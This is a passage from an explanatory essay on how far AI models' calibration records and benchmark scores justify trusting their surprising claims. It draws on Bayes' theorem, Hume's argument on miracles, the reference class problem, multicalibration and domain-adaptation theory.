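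AI models' calibration scores still carry some information. The ignorant forecaster learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, whereas a model taking an ordinary benchmark doesn't find out which of its earlier answers were right. The ignorant method can also require an enormous amount of computing. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers of a kind thought to be impossible to factor efficiently.

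A simpler shortcut is more concerning. A model could learn in training roughly how often its answers are right overall, then state a confidence close to that figure every time. Getting 70% of hard questions right takes knowledge, so such a model might know a lot about earthquakes, but it would have no sense of which answers belong to the other 30%. Its stated confidence in an earthquake forecast would give a listener little information beyond the model's overall accuracy.

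Resolution exposes this shortcut, and Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. But even the Brier score is most useful for comparing forecasts on the same questions. A score of 0.1475 is then better than 0.21, but nobody can tell from either number how close a model came to the best possible score, because that depends on how predictable the answers were.

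A forecaster who knows the subject can also pass a calibration test while holding information back. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An expert who knows this could still forecast only 60% or 40%. She would say 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%. If the two kinds of day are equally common, it will rain on 60% of the days when she says 60%. Jain and Perchet apply their model to a financial platform whose users spend less time on it when its forecasts are too precise, and show that vague forecasts can be its most profitable choice.

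### What a larger record adds

The model in the seismology example stated 90% confidence 2,000 times and was right 1,800 times. If those answers are independent, its true success rate at that level probably lies between 88.7% and 91.3% (the 95% confidence interval). With 18 right out of 20, the interval would be about 70% to 97%.

Checking a model's calibration at very high confidence requires far more data. If a model's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes *n* claims without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A record of 3,000 claims with no errors therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate of no more than about 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 claims with no errors.

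These figures assume independent claims, and test questions often come in families. Fifty questions might draw on the same textbook chapter, so a model that has learned one formula wrongly will miss many of them together. If every family, or cluster, contains *m* claims and the correlation between any two results in a cluster is *ρ*, the record is worth only

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent claims. The divisor is greater than 1 because every claim adds its own variance to the total and also shares some variance with each of the other *m* − 1 claims in its cluster.

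Suppose a record of 10,000 claims consists of 200 clusters of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each cluster. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the record is worth about 926 independent claims. Adding more claims to the same 200 clusters would hardly help. With 5,000 claims in each cluster, the record would contain a million claims but be worth only 999 independent ones, and no number of extra claims could raise that figure above 1,000. If the original 10,000 claims were instead spread over 2,000 clusters of five, the record would be worth more than 5,500 independent claims.

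The same correction applies to runs without errors. If the 3,000 error-free claims came in clusters of 50 with a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 278 independent claims, and the upper limit on the error rate would be roughly 1%, ten times higher than if all 3,000 were independent. The number of questions in a record is therefore a poor guide to how much the record can support. Readers could judge a record better if testers also reported how many separate subjects or sources the questions came from.

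### Accuracy and calibration in current models

Current models show that knowing a lot and recognizing one's own ignorance are different abilities. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, with 68% of answers correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

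Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the benchmark works. An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

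incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. It isn't a calibration score, because the models never state a probability. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a model can have a low rate even if many of the answers it gives are wrong. For example, one model might get 100 of 1,000 questions right and 36 wrong, and decline the other 864. Its hallucination rate is 36 out of 900, or 4%, but 26% of its answers are wrong. A second model might get 900 right and 50 wrong, and decline 50. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but only about 5% of its answers are wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe a single answer should prefer one from the second model.

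The benchmark is still good evidence that a model can be accurate without being cautious. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the best net score, because it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked for probabilities directly. They gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for an answer and the chance that it was correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give an expected Brier score of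 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

The evidence is thin for the paper's main finding, that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, yet both had a Brier score of 0.103. The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, so a tie doesn't mean the two were equally well calibrated. Gemini's expected calibration error was 0.086 and Claude's was 0.069, but that gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

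A more convincing comparison comes from lower in the ranking, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy (69.0% and 69.4%) but calibration errors of 0.096 and 0.198. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was about twice as far from its actual success rate, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show.

The test is small, and its three runs used the same 200 questions, so they don't provide 600 independent results. Some of the "unknowable" questions may also be easier than they look. The better models answered them correctly much more than a quarter of the time, while a human volunteer with internet access got 28% right. Perhaps the wording or the wrong options contain clues to the answers.

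A different failure appears when testers check only averages. Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, using 40 cases that resolved after the models' training ended. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer on the grounds that nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54% of the time when the prompt included a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, panels of invented figures had about the same effect as real ones.

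The models gave 257 probabilities after seeing the full panels. The average was 49.1%, close to the 50.6% of cases in which the price rose. But when a model favored a rise or a fall, it was right only 35.6% of the time. Prices rose in 35.3% of the cases where a model gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, and in 66.7% of those where it gave a 35–45% chance. Errors in the two directions canceled out in the average, as they do inside a bin that is too wide.

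Aggarwal used a method that avoids fixed bins to split the models' Brier score of 0.281 into Murphy's three parts. The calibration penalty was 0.0391, the resolution was 0.0081 and the uncertainty was 0.25. Stating 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The models' probabilities contained almost no useful information about which prices would rise, and they were also badly calibrated.

The 257 answers concern only 40 cases, and models that saw the same case agreed about 90% of the time, mostly by following the recent trend. If trends happened to reverse in those weeks, all the models would have been wrong together, so the result doesn't show that AI models are generally worse than chance at predicting share prices. It is much stronger as a warning about auditing, because it shows that a model can match the base rate almost exactly and still fail at every confidence level that matters.

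### Faults in the questions and answers

A benchmark with the right formula and enough questions can still give the wrong result if some of its answers leaked into the model's training data. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 answers in the seismology example had leaked and the model got all of them right. It would then have been right on only 800 of the other 1,000. The record would look perfectly calibrated, but the model's 90% claims would be right only 80% of the time on new questions.

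Artificial Analysis has checked whether models memorized its published questions by comparing scores on those questions with scores on the ones it keeps private. Across 86 models in October 2026, the correlation between net scores on the two sets was 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public set. Widespread memorization should have made the public scores higher, so this result is reassuring, though a few models could still have benefited from a leak without changing the averages much. The comparison would also miss any fault that both sets share, such as a tendency of the question-writing agent to misread its sources. Because it uses net scores, it doesn't directly test whether calibration would be the same on both sets.

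Errors in the answer key limit how much confidence a record can support. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is right 99.5% of the time will score about 97.5%. The test therefore can't show whether claims a model makes with 99.9% confidence are right that often. A perfect score would be suspicious, since the model would have had to reproduce the key's mistakes. Automatic grading can add more errors, for example when a grader has to decide whether "25" is close enough to 24.8.

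The choice of questions can distort a calibration record even when every answer is graded correctly. If a model makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence and 900 are true, a developer who dropped half of the 100 misses before publishing could report a success rate of nearly 95%. Independent testers can cause the opposite distortion if they remove questions that models find easy. Dropping half of the correct answers would leave 450 right out of 550, or 82%, and the well-calibrated model would look overconfident. AA-Omniscience selects for difficulty in this way, and version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores of most models on the new version to that change.

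Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. A listener who sees only a summary score may never learn about such choices.

Keeping questions private protects them from leaking, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, so a novice would have to trust the testers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own benchmark. Publishing a sample of the questions, as Artificial Analysis does, is a reasonable compromise if the private ones were written and selected in the same way. Questions about events after a model's training ended avoid both problems, because nobody knows the answers in advance and anyone can look them up later. However, the testers have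 to wait for the events to happen.

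## Why a good average record can mislead about surprising claims

A record with sound questions and a correct answer key can still mislead people about a claim like the earthquake forecast. The second premise is that the new claim is relevantly like the scored ones. This can be false even if people keep asking the same kinds of question the model was good at, because answers that contradict experts are a small and unusual part of what it says.

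When a model and the experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one side must be wrong. Suppose the experts are right 99% of the time and the model 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model alone is right on 0.95% of questions, and the experts alone are right on 4.95%. The model is therefore right in only about 16% of the disagreements, although it is right 95% of the time overall. A model that learned from the experts' writings probably shares some of their mistakes, which lowers the figure further. If both sides are wrong together on 0.5% of questions, the figure falls to 10%.

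By the same arithmetic, a model that is more accurate than the experts is more likely to be right when they disagree. If the model were right 99% of the time and the experts 95%, and their mistakes were independent, the model would be right in 84% of the disagreements.

### Fifty-nine surprising assertions

The problem is worse when very few dissenting claims are true. Suppose a model considers 10,000 hypotheses that contradict the consensus in their fields, and 10 of them are true. It asserts nine of the true ones and 50 of the false ones, and rejects the rest. It has judged 9,949 of the 10,000 correctly, or 99.5%, but only nine of its 59 assertions, or 15%, are true.

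Now suppose the model stated 90% confidence in each of the 59 claims, and that they are part of a record of 10,000 claims made with that confidence. The other 9,941 are ordinary claims, and 90% of them are true. Overall, 89.6% of the claims in the record are then true. Chance alone could easily move that figure by half a point, so testers would have no reason to suspect a fault. If 90.4% of the ordinary claims had been true, exactly 9,000 of the 10,000 claims would have been true.

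The Brier score would hardly reveal the problem either. Lowering the model's confidence in the 59 claims from 90% to 15% would improve its score on the whole record only from about 0.094 to 0.090.

The model in this example is still useful. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 10,000 hypotheses were true would give each a 0.1% chance, and the model's assertion raises that to 15%. A list of 59 hypotheses that included nine of the ten true ones would help a scientist looking for neglected ideas. But anyone who gave each hypothesis on the list a 90% chance of being true would be badly overconfident.

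### The calculation behind the example

The 15% figure follows from Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence should change a probability. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of the hypotheses that are true. Let *h* be the hit rate, the chance that the model asserts a hypothesis if it is true, and let *a* be the false alarm rate, the chance that the model asserts a hypothesis if it is false. A share *bh* of all the hypotheses are both true and asserted, and a share (1 − *b*)*a* are false but asserted. So

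P(true, if asserted) = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

In the example *b* is 0.1%, *h* is 90% and *a* is about 0.5% (50 out of 9,990), which gives 15%. The theorem is easier to follow in terms of odds:

odds after the assertion = odds before × (*h* ÷ *a*)

The model is about 180 times more likely to assert a hypothesis if it is true than if it is false, so its assertion is strong evidence. But the odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 180 raises them only to about 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%. For 90% confidence to be right, the model could have asserted only one of the 9,990 false hypotheses.

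The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table keeps the model's hit rate and false alarm rate the same and changes only the number of true hypotheses.

| True hypotheses in 10,000 | True assertions | False assertions | Share of assertions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 95% |

Nobody knows which row best matches real science. If the list of hypotheses included every crank theory, very few would be true. The share would probably be higher if the list included only proposals that specialists had taken seriously before rejecting them.

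Forensic scientists face a similar problem. In *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, Biedermann gives the example of an examiner who compares the features of two fingerprints. The examiner reports a match 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. If the chance of a match was 10.9% before the report, a reported match raises it to only 69%. Biedermann calls it the "accuracy fallacy" to assume that a report must be highly accurate because its source has a high hit rate. He argues that further tests of examiners are necessary but can't settle how accurate a particular report is, because that also depends on what else people know about the case.

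### Hume and the lottery

David Hume made a related argument in "Of Miracles" (1748). He held that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Millican (2025) points out in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that Hume saw that base rates matter long before psychologists studied people's tendency to ignore them.

The maxim works well for a simple medical test. In Millican's example, one person in a million has a genetic condition, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time whether or not a person has the condition. If a billion people took the test, 999 people with the condition would test positive, but so would 999,999 people without it. Only about one positive result in 1,002 would therefore be correct.

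Hume's contemporary Richard Price replied that an event's improbability does not by itself weaken testimony. He argued that if a witness with no motive to deceive is wrong one time in ten, what the witness reports has a 90% chance of being true, however unlikely it was beforehand. Lotteries seem to support him. Millican imagines a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a newspaper that prints the right winning number 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. If the newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won, the ticket's holder should be 99% confident that she has won. Yet Hume's maxim seems to imply that she should not believe the report, because the chance of a mistake was 1% and the chance of ticket 718 winning was only 0.1%.

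She should compare two ways in which the paper could have come to print 718:

- The number won, and the paper reported it correctly: 0.1% × 99% = 0.099%.
- Another number won, and the paper wrongly printed 718: 99.9% × 1% × (1 ÷ 999) = 0.001%.

A mistake could have produced any of 999 wrong numbers, so it was very unlikely to produce 718. The report is 99 times as likely to be true as false.

Mathematicians have understood the difference between these cases for two centuries. Laplace's *On the Probability of Testimonies* compares two problems. In one, a witness announces the number of a ticket drawn from an urn. In the other, a witness announces that the white ball has been drawn from an urn holding one white ball and many black ones. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* gives the results for 1,000 tickets or balls and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. The announced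 ticket number has a 90% chance of being right, as Price would have said, but the chance that the ball is white is only 9 in 1,008. The results differ because a witness who misreports a ticket has 999 wrong numbers to choose from, while one who misreports a black ball can only say "white".

Many of an AI model's answers are like the lottery report. If someone asks for the 1,000th prime number and the model answers 7,919, that number may have seemed very unlikely beforehand. But a mistake could have produced any of thousands of other numbers, so a good record on arithmetic is a good reason to believe the answer. The earthquake forecast is more like the white ball. The model had to say whether the quiet fault would rupture within fifty years, and if the true answer is no, any mistake produces the same surprising yes.

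Extra detail makes a claim safer to believe only if the model's mistakes would be spread across many different wrong answers. Suppose the newspaper clerk's friend holds ticket 718, and half of the clerk's mistakes consist of printing that number. The chance that a report of 718 is true then falls from 99% to about 17%. Similarly, a model might pick up a detailed but false theory from enthusiasts who have written about it at length. It would then make the same mistake repeatedly, and the detail would be no sign that the theory was true.

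Millican revises Hume's maxim to allow for this. In his version, testimony can raise the probability of an unlikely event above 50% only if a false report of that particular event would be even less likely than the event. The model with 59 assertions fails this test because only 0.1% of the hypotheses are true, while the model asserts 0.5% of the false ones.

The number of surprising claims a source makes is also evidence about its reliability. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, who tells one improbable story after another about unrelated events. Each story supports only the event it describes, but all of them support the hypothesis that he is a liar, much as repeated lottery wins by one person suggest cheating. People can apply this reasoning to a model before anyone has checked its claims. If they have good reason to think that no more than 10 of the 10,000 hypotheses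 are true, a model that asserts 59 of them must be wrong about at least 49. This reasoning does not justify rejecting a lone surprising claim from a source that rarely makes them.

### Which group does a claim belong to?

To use a base rate, a listener has to decide which group of claims to take it from. The earthquake forecast is one of the model's claims at 90% confidence, one of its claims about earthquakes, and one of its claims that contradict a whole field. The share of true claims may differ between these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

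Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid to get in. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10% if he counts as a former Scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. He is the only Canadian former Scout there, so narrowing the group to people who are both leaves no one to compare him with.

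Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this difficulty also affect the main rivals to the frequency account of probability, though people often treat it as a problem for the frequency account alone. He suggests that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so there may be no single probability that Alfred sneaked in. Even if he is right, a listener still needs to know which condition to use when deciding what to believe.

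Hume's own essay describes an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost, and Hume thought the prince had reasoned justly. The prince had seen only liquid water, but he had never seen water in a cold climate. Anyone who dismisses a dissenting claim because such claims are usually false risks being wrong in the same way, since the claim may differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters.

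Narrower groups are usually more relevant, but they contain fewer cases. Biedermann notes that lawyers have argued that the best reference class for an event is the narrowest one, the event itself, which leaves no data. He describes a more practical approach, which is to start with a general error rate and adjust it for the case at hand. For a forecast that contradicts the experts, the model's overall success rate at 90% confidence is a poor starting point, and its success rate on earlier claims that contradicted experts would be much better.

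Testers could learn a lot by marking the claims that contradicted expert opinion and publishing a separate score for them, even if only a few had been checked. Suppose a model contradicted experts in ten independent claims it made with 90% confidence. If such claims were right 90% of the time, it would get five or fewer of the ten right only about once in 600 tries. A model like the one with 59 assertions would nearly always do that badly.

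### Calibration within many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed a stricter standard that requires this sort of separate scoring. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses unfair predictions. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community but far too low for members who could easily repay.

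Their solution, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within every group in a collection chosen by its users. The groups can overlap. For an AI model, they might be claims about earthquakes, claims about rare events and claims that contradict expert opinion. The model with 59 assertions would fail this test, because only 15% of the claims it made with 90% confidence against expert opinion were true.

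An algorithm can make a predictor multicalibrated by correcting it repeatedly. It finds a chosen group in which the average stated probability differs noticeably from the share of true outcomes, shifts the predictions for that group, and repeats until no such group remains. Each shift lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. The predictor is then approximately calibrated in all the chosen groups. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups but much faster as the rarest group gets rarer.

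The algorithm can correct a group only if someone has found out how many of the group's claims were true. If nobody has checked any of the model's dissenting claims, the data are equally consistent with 90% of them being true and with 15%. Testers can't solve the problem by asking for calibration in every possible group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn to make from a small sample. Testers might use dissenting claims that people have since checked, but they would have to assume that the unchecked ones are similar.

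Roth and Tolbert offer a more hopeful result about predictors that disagree. If two predictors often give very different probabilities, the cases on which they differ form a reference class. The share of true outcomes in that class can't match both sets of predictions, so checking the outcomes will show that at least one predictor is wrong and how to improve it. In their illustration, roughly 34,000 checked cases are enough to bring two fairly good predictors within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

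An AI model and a scientific consensus are a little like two such predictors. The model gave the 59 claims a probability of 90%, and the experts would have given them about 0.1%, but 15% were true. Both were wrong, although the experts were much closer.

But the result doesn't help much with rare disagreements. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, the two predictions may still differ widely on the other 5% of cases, and the 59 claims are only 0.6% of the 10,000 claims at 90% confidence. By the same formula, reducing both the five-point gap and the 5% share to one-tenth of their size would take more than 100 million checked cases. Roth and Tolbert also stress that their method works for large numbers of predictions and can't settle the right probability for a single case.

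### Does a discount count the experts' doubts twice?

Defenders of the model could object that lowering its 90% estimate because experts reject the claim counts the same doubt twice. The model may have started with a very low probability for that same reason, then raised it to 90% because of strong evidence.

This would be a serious mistake if the model's confidence were right. Suppose the model had asserted nine of the true hypotheses and only one of the false ones, again at 90%, so that its confidence matched its accuracy. A listener who converted the 90% to odds of 9 to 1 and multiplied them by the starting odds of 1 to 999 would wrongly give each claim a chance of less than 1%, because the 90% already included the starting odds.

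Philosophers have studied when one person should simply adopt another's probabilities. Haim Gaifman proposed a basic condition in 1988. To treat a source as an expert about a claim *H* is to accept, for every number *x*, that

P(*H*, if the expert gives *H* a probability of *x*) = *x*

Ned Hall later distinguished two reasons for deferring in this way. A "database expert" has more information than the listener, while an "analyst expert" is better at judging what a given body of information supports. Someone who knows something an analyst expert doesn't should therefore ask what probability the analyst would give in light of it. Adam Elga similarly says that a person with information a weather forecaster lacks should defer to the probability the forecaster would assign given that information.

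Anyone who hears the earthquake forecast knows more than the number 90%. She also knows that the claim contradicts the experts. She should therefore adopt the model's figure only if

P(*H*, if the model states *x* and *H* contradicts the experts) = *x*

A good overall record supports Gaifman's condition for the model's claims on average. The objection about double counting requires a stricter condition, that the model be calibrated among the claims that contradict experts. If a model meets this condition, discounting its claims further would count the experts' doubts twice. The model with 59 assertions doesn't meet it, so a listener who lowers its 90% to 15% is correcting an error. This holds even if the model has read the experts' work, since it may have given their opinion too little weight.

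A model's confidence can also carry over the wrong base rate from training. Suppose it learned to state confidence on statements of which half were true. If it judges hypotheses the same way when only one in 1,000 is true, its 90% means only that the evidence favors the hypothesis by 9 to 1. The listener should multiply those odds by the prior odds of 1 to 999, which gives a probability below 1%. The same calculation would be a mistake if the model had already accounted for the low base rate, and the stated confidence alone does not show whether it had.

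Users can tell the model why the experts reject the claim, then ask for its confidence again. If the figure drops from 90% to 40%, the model probably hadn't fully accounted for those reasons. If it stays at 90%, the model may have already accounted for them, or it may be ignoring them. A drop might also partly reflect how authoritative the objections sounded, since panels of invented figures made models much more likely to state a probability in Aggarwal's stock-price experiments.

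### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The listener also has to decide what to do with her own reasons for doubt. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons. As Lange explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the usual argument for this view relies on track records. If an authority is right more often than the listener, she will tend to do worse by combining its verdict with her own reasons than by simply accepting it.

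Lange rejects this view for AI systems. He argues that an AI system may have missed reasons that its user knows about, and that a record of success can lead users to assume it has considered everything. He prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is one strong reason among others. On his account, users should normally defer to a system of proven reliability, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

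- The claim lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system probably didn't consider.

The earthquake forecast clearly raises the question of whether to trust the model or the experts it contradicts. It may also fall outside the domain where the model's calibration was tested, if testers never scored the model on claims that contradicted the accepted view in a field.

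The track-record argument has the same weakness as the calibration record because both rely on averages. People who replaced their own reasons with the model's verdict would do well on the 9,941 ordinary claims, but they would be 90% confident in the 59 surprising ones, only 15% of which were true. Defenders of Zagzebski's view could reply that the model is an authority only where it outperforms the experts, and that nobody has shown it does so when it contradicts them, so people should defer to the experts in those cases. But they would then give each of the 59 claims a chance of about 0.1%, which is far too low. To reach 15%, they have to combine the experts' judgment with the model's.

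The example therefore supports Lange's total-evidence view, although a listener can't use his four conditions to work out how far to move her estimate once she has stopped deferring. For that she would need the model's hit rate and false alarm rate on dissenting claims, which she may not be able to get. Without them, she can reasonably say only that the chance of an earthquake on the quiet fault is probably higher than the seismologists' estimate and lower than the model's. That may still be enough to act on, since even a 5% chance of a major earthquake near a city within fifty years would justify putting instruments on the fault.

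## Why checked claims are not a fair sample of unchecked ones

Claims that contradict experts are a special case of a wider problem. A calibration record contains only claims that somebody could check, but people want to use it to judge claims that nobody can check. Pollsters face a similar problem when people who answer the phone vote differently from people who don't, and calling more numbers doesn't fix it.

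Machine learning researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because their systems are often used on data unlike the data they were tested on. Their results show when a score on one set of questions also holds for another, and what assumptions that requires.

### Different questions or different answers

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter that a developer trains on one group's email and then adapts for a new user. Suppose the new user receives far more newsletters than the group did but agrees with them about which messages are spam. The mix of messages has changed but the correct way to sort each one hasn't, which researchers call covariate shift. Now suppose she receives the same mix of email but regards newsletters as spam, whereas the group wanted to read them. The correct answers for the same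 messages have changed, which researchers call concept shift.

Let *x* be what the tester knows about a question and *y* its correct answer. Under covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes.

Concept shift can affect even factual claims, such as whether a fault is dangerous, whose truth doesn't depend on who asks. This is because *x* never includes everything that bears on the answer. Suppose a model has learned, from countries with a thousand years of written records, that a fault with no recorded earthquakes is nearly always inactive. In a country whose records go back only 150 years, a fault can fit the same description and still be dangerous, but the model would still say it is almost certainly inactive.

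### Reweighting the record

Testers can correct for covariate shift with simple arithmetic. Suppose a record contains 9,000 easy claims, of which 98% were true, and 1,000 hard ones, of which 70% were true. Overall, 95.2% were true. If 90% of the unchecked claims are hard, and the model does as well on each kind as it did before, the expected accuracy is

10% × 98% + 90% × 70% = 72.8%

Calculating this figure doesn't require checking any new claims. The general method weights each scored claim by the ratio P(*x* among new claims) ÷ P(*x* among scored claims). Here each easy claim gets a weight of 1/9 and each hard claim a weight of 9. The estimate now depends almost entirely on the 1,000 hard claims, so the margin of error grows from about 0.4 percentage points to about 2.6, even if the claims are independent.

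Calibration needs the same correction. Suppose that of the seismology model's 2,000 claims at 90% confidence, 1,600 were easy, with 1,520 of them right, and 400 were hard, with 280 right. The model looks perfectly calibrated, because 1,800 of the 2,000 claims were right. If 90% of the claims had been hard, and the model's accuracy on easy and hard claims had stayed the same, only 72.5% would have been right.

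Testers using this method have to sort claims into kinds that predict the model's mistakes, and human ideas of difficulty may be a poor guide. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for AI. They compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the human measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. For the number of steps, the correlation was 0.49 on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. Reweighting a record by school grade might therefore correct very little.

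### Claims of a kind nobody has scored

Now suppose that 40% of the unchecked claims belong to a kind that no tester has scored, such as fifty-year forecasts. The other 60% have the same mix of easy and hard claims as before, so 72.8% of them should be true, which adds 43.7 percentage points to the overall accuracy. The unscored claims could add anything from 0 points, if all of them are false, to 40, if all are true. The listener can therefore place the overall accuracy only between about 44% and 84%.

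Scoring more easy and hard claims, even ten million, would not narrow this range. Reweighting works only if every kind of claim among the new ones also occurs among the scored ones, which statisticians call the overlap condition. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lists it as one of two requirements for correcting a biased sample, along with the rule linking questions to answers staying the same. Without overlap, the weight for the missing kind would be 40% divided by zero. A single scored forecast among the 10,000 claims would satisfy the condition, but its weight would be 4,000, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether that forecast was right.

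If the listener assumes that the model's forecasts are right at least half the time, but no more often than its hard claims, the range narrows to between 64% and 72%. She may have good reasons for both assumptions, but they don't come from the calibration record.

She could also put the forecast in a broader category, such as "hard claims about earthquakes", which has plenty of examples in the record. But she would then be assuming that the model is as reliable about the next fifty years as it is on hard questions about past earthquakes.

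### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David and colleagues found a limit on how badly a system can do on new data, without assuming that the rule linking questions to answers stays exactly the same. They consider a set *H* of possible rules, each of which sorts cases into two groups, such as true claims and false ones. Let *h* be the rule in use, *ε*ₛ(*h*) its error rate on the old cases and *ε*ₜ(*h*) its error rate on the new ones. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that

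*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

The error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on old cases, plus a measure of how much the two sets differ, plus the combined error of the single rule that does best across both.

Any two rules in *H* disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones. The largest gap between these two fractions, across all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. Estimating it doesn't require the correct answers, because it depends only on how often the rules disagree with each other.

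The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total that any rule in *H* can achieve when its error rates on the old and new cases are added together. Call that rule *h\**. The proof uses it as a stepping stone:

1. The error rate of *h* on the new cases is at most the error rate of *h\** there plus how often the two rules disagree there.
2. They disagree on the new cases at most ½*d* more often than on the old ones.
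3. They disagree on the old cases no more often than their two error rates there combined.

Adding these together gives the bound. If a model's error rate on the old claims is 4.8%, ½*d* is 10 points, and *λ* is 2 points, its error rate on the new claims is at most 16.8%. If *λ* is 50 points, the bound rises to 64.8%, which is of little use.

*λ* includes the error rate of *h\** on the new cases, and nobody can count errors without the answers. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes *λ* as unobserved. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small *λ* as the most relevant case, which is reasonable for spam, because most people agree about what spam is. When the new cases are claims nobody can check, we can't assume that one rule works well on both the old and the new cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), which covers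 many later bounds, says that a term for the difference between the two sets of cases seems inevitable, and repeats Ben-David's warning about a large *λ*.

The bound can also fail because *H* is too flexible. If *H* contains two rules that agree on every old case and disagree on every new one, ½*d* is 100 points and the bound is useless whatever *λ* is. A smaller set of rules can reduce *d*, but leaving out good rules can raise *λ*.

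### Why unlabeled questions are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method using only a model's scored answers and the text of new questions can work out its accuracy on those questions for every model and every kind of shift. Without restrictions on the model, its accuracy can be worked out only if the available information already fixes how likely each answer to the new questions is to be correct, so estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible answers.

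The same evidence can support two different estimates. Suppose a model has made 1,000 scored claims, of which 800 were true. Of the true claims, 720 were short and 80 were long. Of the 200 false claims, 80 were short and 120 were long. We want to estimate how many claims are true in a new, unchecked batch, where 60% of the claims are short, compared with 80% in the record.

In the batch, 60% of the claims are short. If the batch differs by covariate shift, 90% of short claims and 40% of long ones are still true, so 70% of the batch is true. If it differs by what researchers call label shift, the share of true claims has changed, but 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones are still short. In that case, 60% of the batch can be short only if 40% of it is true. Both explanations fit everything the listener can see, but the accuracies they imply differ by 30 points.

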